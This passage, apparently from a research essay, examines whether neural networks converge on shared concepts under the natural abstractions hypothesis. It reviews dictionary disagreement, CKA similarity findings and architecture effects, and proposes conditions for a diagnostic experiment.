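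Blaming the tools for disagreement currently seems more like a justified explanation than an ad hoc excuse. Dictionaries disagree even when trained on the same network, which is evidence of a fault in the tools whether or not the natural abstractions hypothesis is true. Theories of this fault have also made risky predictions. Peng and colleagues, for instance, predicted that general features lost from medium-sized dictionaries would return in larger ones, and they did, although differences in sparsity explained some of the effect. These successes make it reasonable to discount some disagreements, but they aren't evidence for natural abstractions, because theories about dictionaries don't predict that different learners will share concepts.

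Once a tool reliably recovers planted concepts under realistic conditions, defenders of natural abstractions can't keep blaming it for disagreement without finding a new fault that someone can check. If three tools with independent flaws all passed such tests and then found disagreement, each with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, belief in natural abstractions would fall from 50% to 1.5%. Existing tools share too many assumptions to justify multiplying their ratios, and they haven't consistently found disagreement either. When Wang and colleagues matched features by activity, changing the network reduced the match much less than the dictionaries' own inconsistency did.

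Lakatos also held that a degenerating programme can recover. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he thought people could reasonably abandon such a programme even without a better one to replace it. Repeated failures by tested tools could therefore be a good reason to stop relying on natural abstractions in plans for AI alignment, even if nobody had another theory of how learners form concepts.

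### Agreement by the same standard

If researchers discount disagreement because it could have causes other than the learners' concepts, they should treat agreement the same way. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners agree because they share a world. But networks also share training text, architectures and objectives, any of which could make them similar whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose that, because of these shared causes, the chance of agreement is 95% if the hypothesis is true and 85% if it is false. Agreement would then raise belief in the hypothesis from 50% to only 53%.

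Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested two of these causes. They trained pairs of small networks on the same kinds of data but varied how many examples each pair shared. CKA, the similarity score based on all pairs of inputs, generally rose with the number of shared examples, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. A shared world can't explain this rise, because both networks in a pair always learned from the same kinds of data.

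They also varied the task while keeping the examples the same. Each image contained a shape and a digit in some colour. The tasks ranged from no overlap, where one network identified only the shape and the other only the digit, to full overlap, where both identified the shape, digit and colour. CKA was higher when the tasks overlapped more.

This fits Harwood's view that shared goals produce shared concepts, but the experiment also raised the number of possible labels from about ten to 800, so the networks with identical tasks had to encode far more of each image. They may have become similar because their tasks were more demanding, as Wentworth would predict. To separate the two explanations, one could give two networks equally detailed tasks that don't overlap. Li and colleagues used networks with the same architecture in each pair, so their results don't show how much similarity the architecture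 causes.

Architecture may account for much of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Networks with random weights had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Chance overlap is below 0.01, so the random networks must have been similar because of their design and the shared problems.

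Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart. This is too strong as a general conclusion, because the trained models' CKA reached 0.944 in their middle layers, so the comparison may depend on which layers are included. Trained networks could also share concepts that random ones lack and still have lower overall similarity. But the result shows that a high score needn't reflect anything the networks have learned. For individual features, the same control was more favourable to natural abstractions: many features of a trained GPT-2 reappeared across dictionaries, but few features of a random one did.

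Similarity also didn't reliably track success. Models were more alike on hard problems, with a CKA of 0.897 on those that at most four of 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. This pattern was clear for science questions and common misconceptions, negligible for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics. Models can therefore represent a problem similarly without understanding it. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of hard problems, which would make the models' activations more alike, but they established only a correlation.

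*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found signs that architecture affects convergence. Three models that read text from left to right were more similar to one another by CKA than to a model that reads in both directions. Architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the training data or the organisation that trained the model. But nearest-neighbour overlap didn't separate the two kinds of model, and models with different architectures often have different training objectives too, so the paper leaves open how far convergence depends on architecture.

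There is a great deal of evidence that representations resemble one another, but it is much less clear why they do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", across architectures and types of data and even between networks and brains. The same paper points out that measured similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the models. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The chance levels that Gröger and colleagues identified are another reason for caution, at least for uncalibrated scores.

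### Conditions for a diagnostic experiment

An experiment is diagnostic if agreement and disagreement would both change belief substantially, which requires separate learners. If copies of one architecture trained on the same text agree, the shared architecture or text could explain it, and a model trained on another model's output can inherit its concepts. Ideally, the learners would have different architectures and senses, and none would learn from human descriptions, which already contain human concepts.

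Researchers should also vary the data and the goals independently. Two learners can train on data from the same world without sharing any examples, which removes the effect that Li and colleagues found. To test whether the world matters more than the goal, researchers should compare pairs that share a goal but not a world with pairs that share a world but not a goal. Every goal should reward general skills.

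Researchers have to fix the matching criterion, including which layers they will compare, before seeing the results. They could require that a linear map recover a given concept on new inputs with a stated accuracy. A stricter criterion could reject a match for irrelevant reasons. In a simple model that Shi and colleagues analysed, two learners with different objectives come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. A criterion that required equal distances would miss this agreement. Shi and colleagues also announced several of their predictions before testing them. The main ones held in the simple models, but results from trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions contradicted several.

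Testing one pair of networks isn't enough, because whether they match may depend on the seed. Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable if independently trained pairs meet the criterion with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. They call it obstructed if the probability stays below a clearly lower level, such as 60%, under every change of a given kind, such as every increase in training data. Results between the two levels are inconclusive. If both levels were stated in advance, defenders and critics would know which results they have to accept.

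Controls have to check that the procedure matches a concept planted in both networks and does not match one planted in only one of them. The planted concepts should include some that lie on curves and some that share a few dimensions, because a tool that finds only well-separated directions could fail on real networks. Researchers should also run the entire procedure on networks with random weights to measure the level of agreement that trained networks have to exceed.

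Finally, the experiment should cover a wide range of capability. Researchers could measure capability by how well each learner predicts new situations in its world. If the hypothesis is true, agreement should rise with capability and exceed the random-network level by a growing margin. If the most capable learners still disagreed after the tool had passed its controls, the disagreement would be hard to blame on weak learners or a poor tool.

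A simulated world of gears could meet most of these conditions. One network might receive video and another readings of heat and sound, with different long-term goals that both require predicting many things about the gears. The designers would know each gear's speed and temperature, so they could test whether both networks represent these two quantities and keep them separate. They could also change a network's representation of each quantity and check whether its predictions change accordingly. This would address Landau and Keren's point that what a representation stands for depends on its role in the system, which similarity scores don't reveal.

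A simulation contains only the regularities its designers put there, so agreement between learners trained in one would show that learners find natural abstractions where they exist, but not that the real world has them. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train networks on physical measurements instead of human text.
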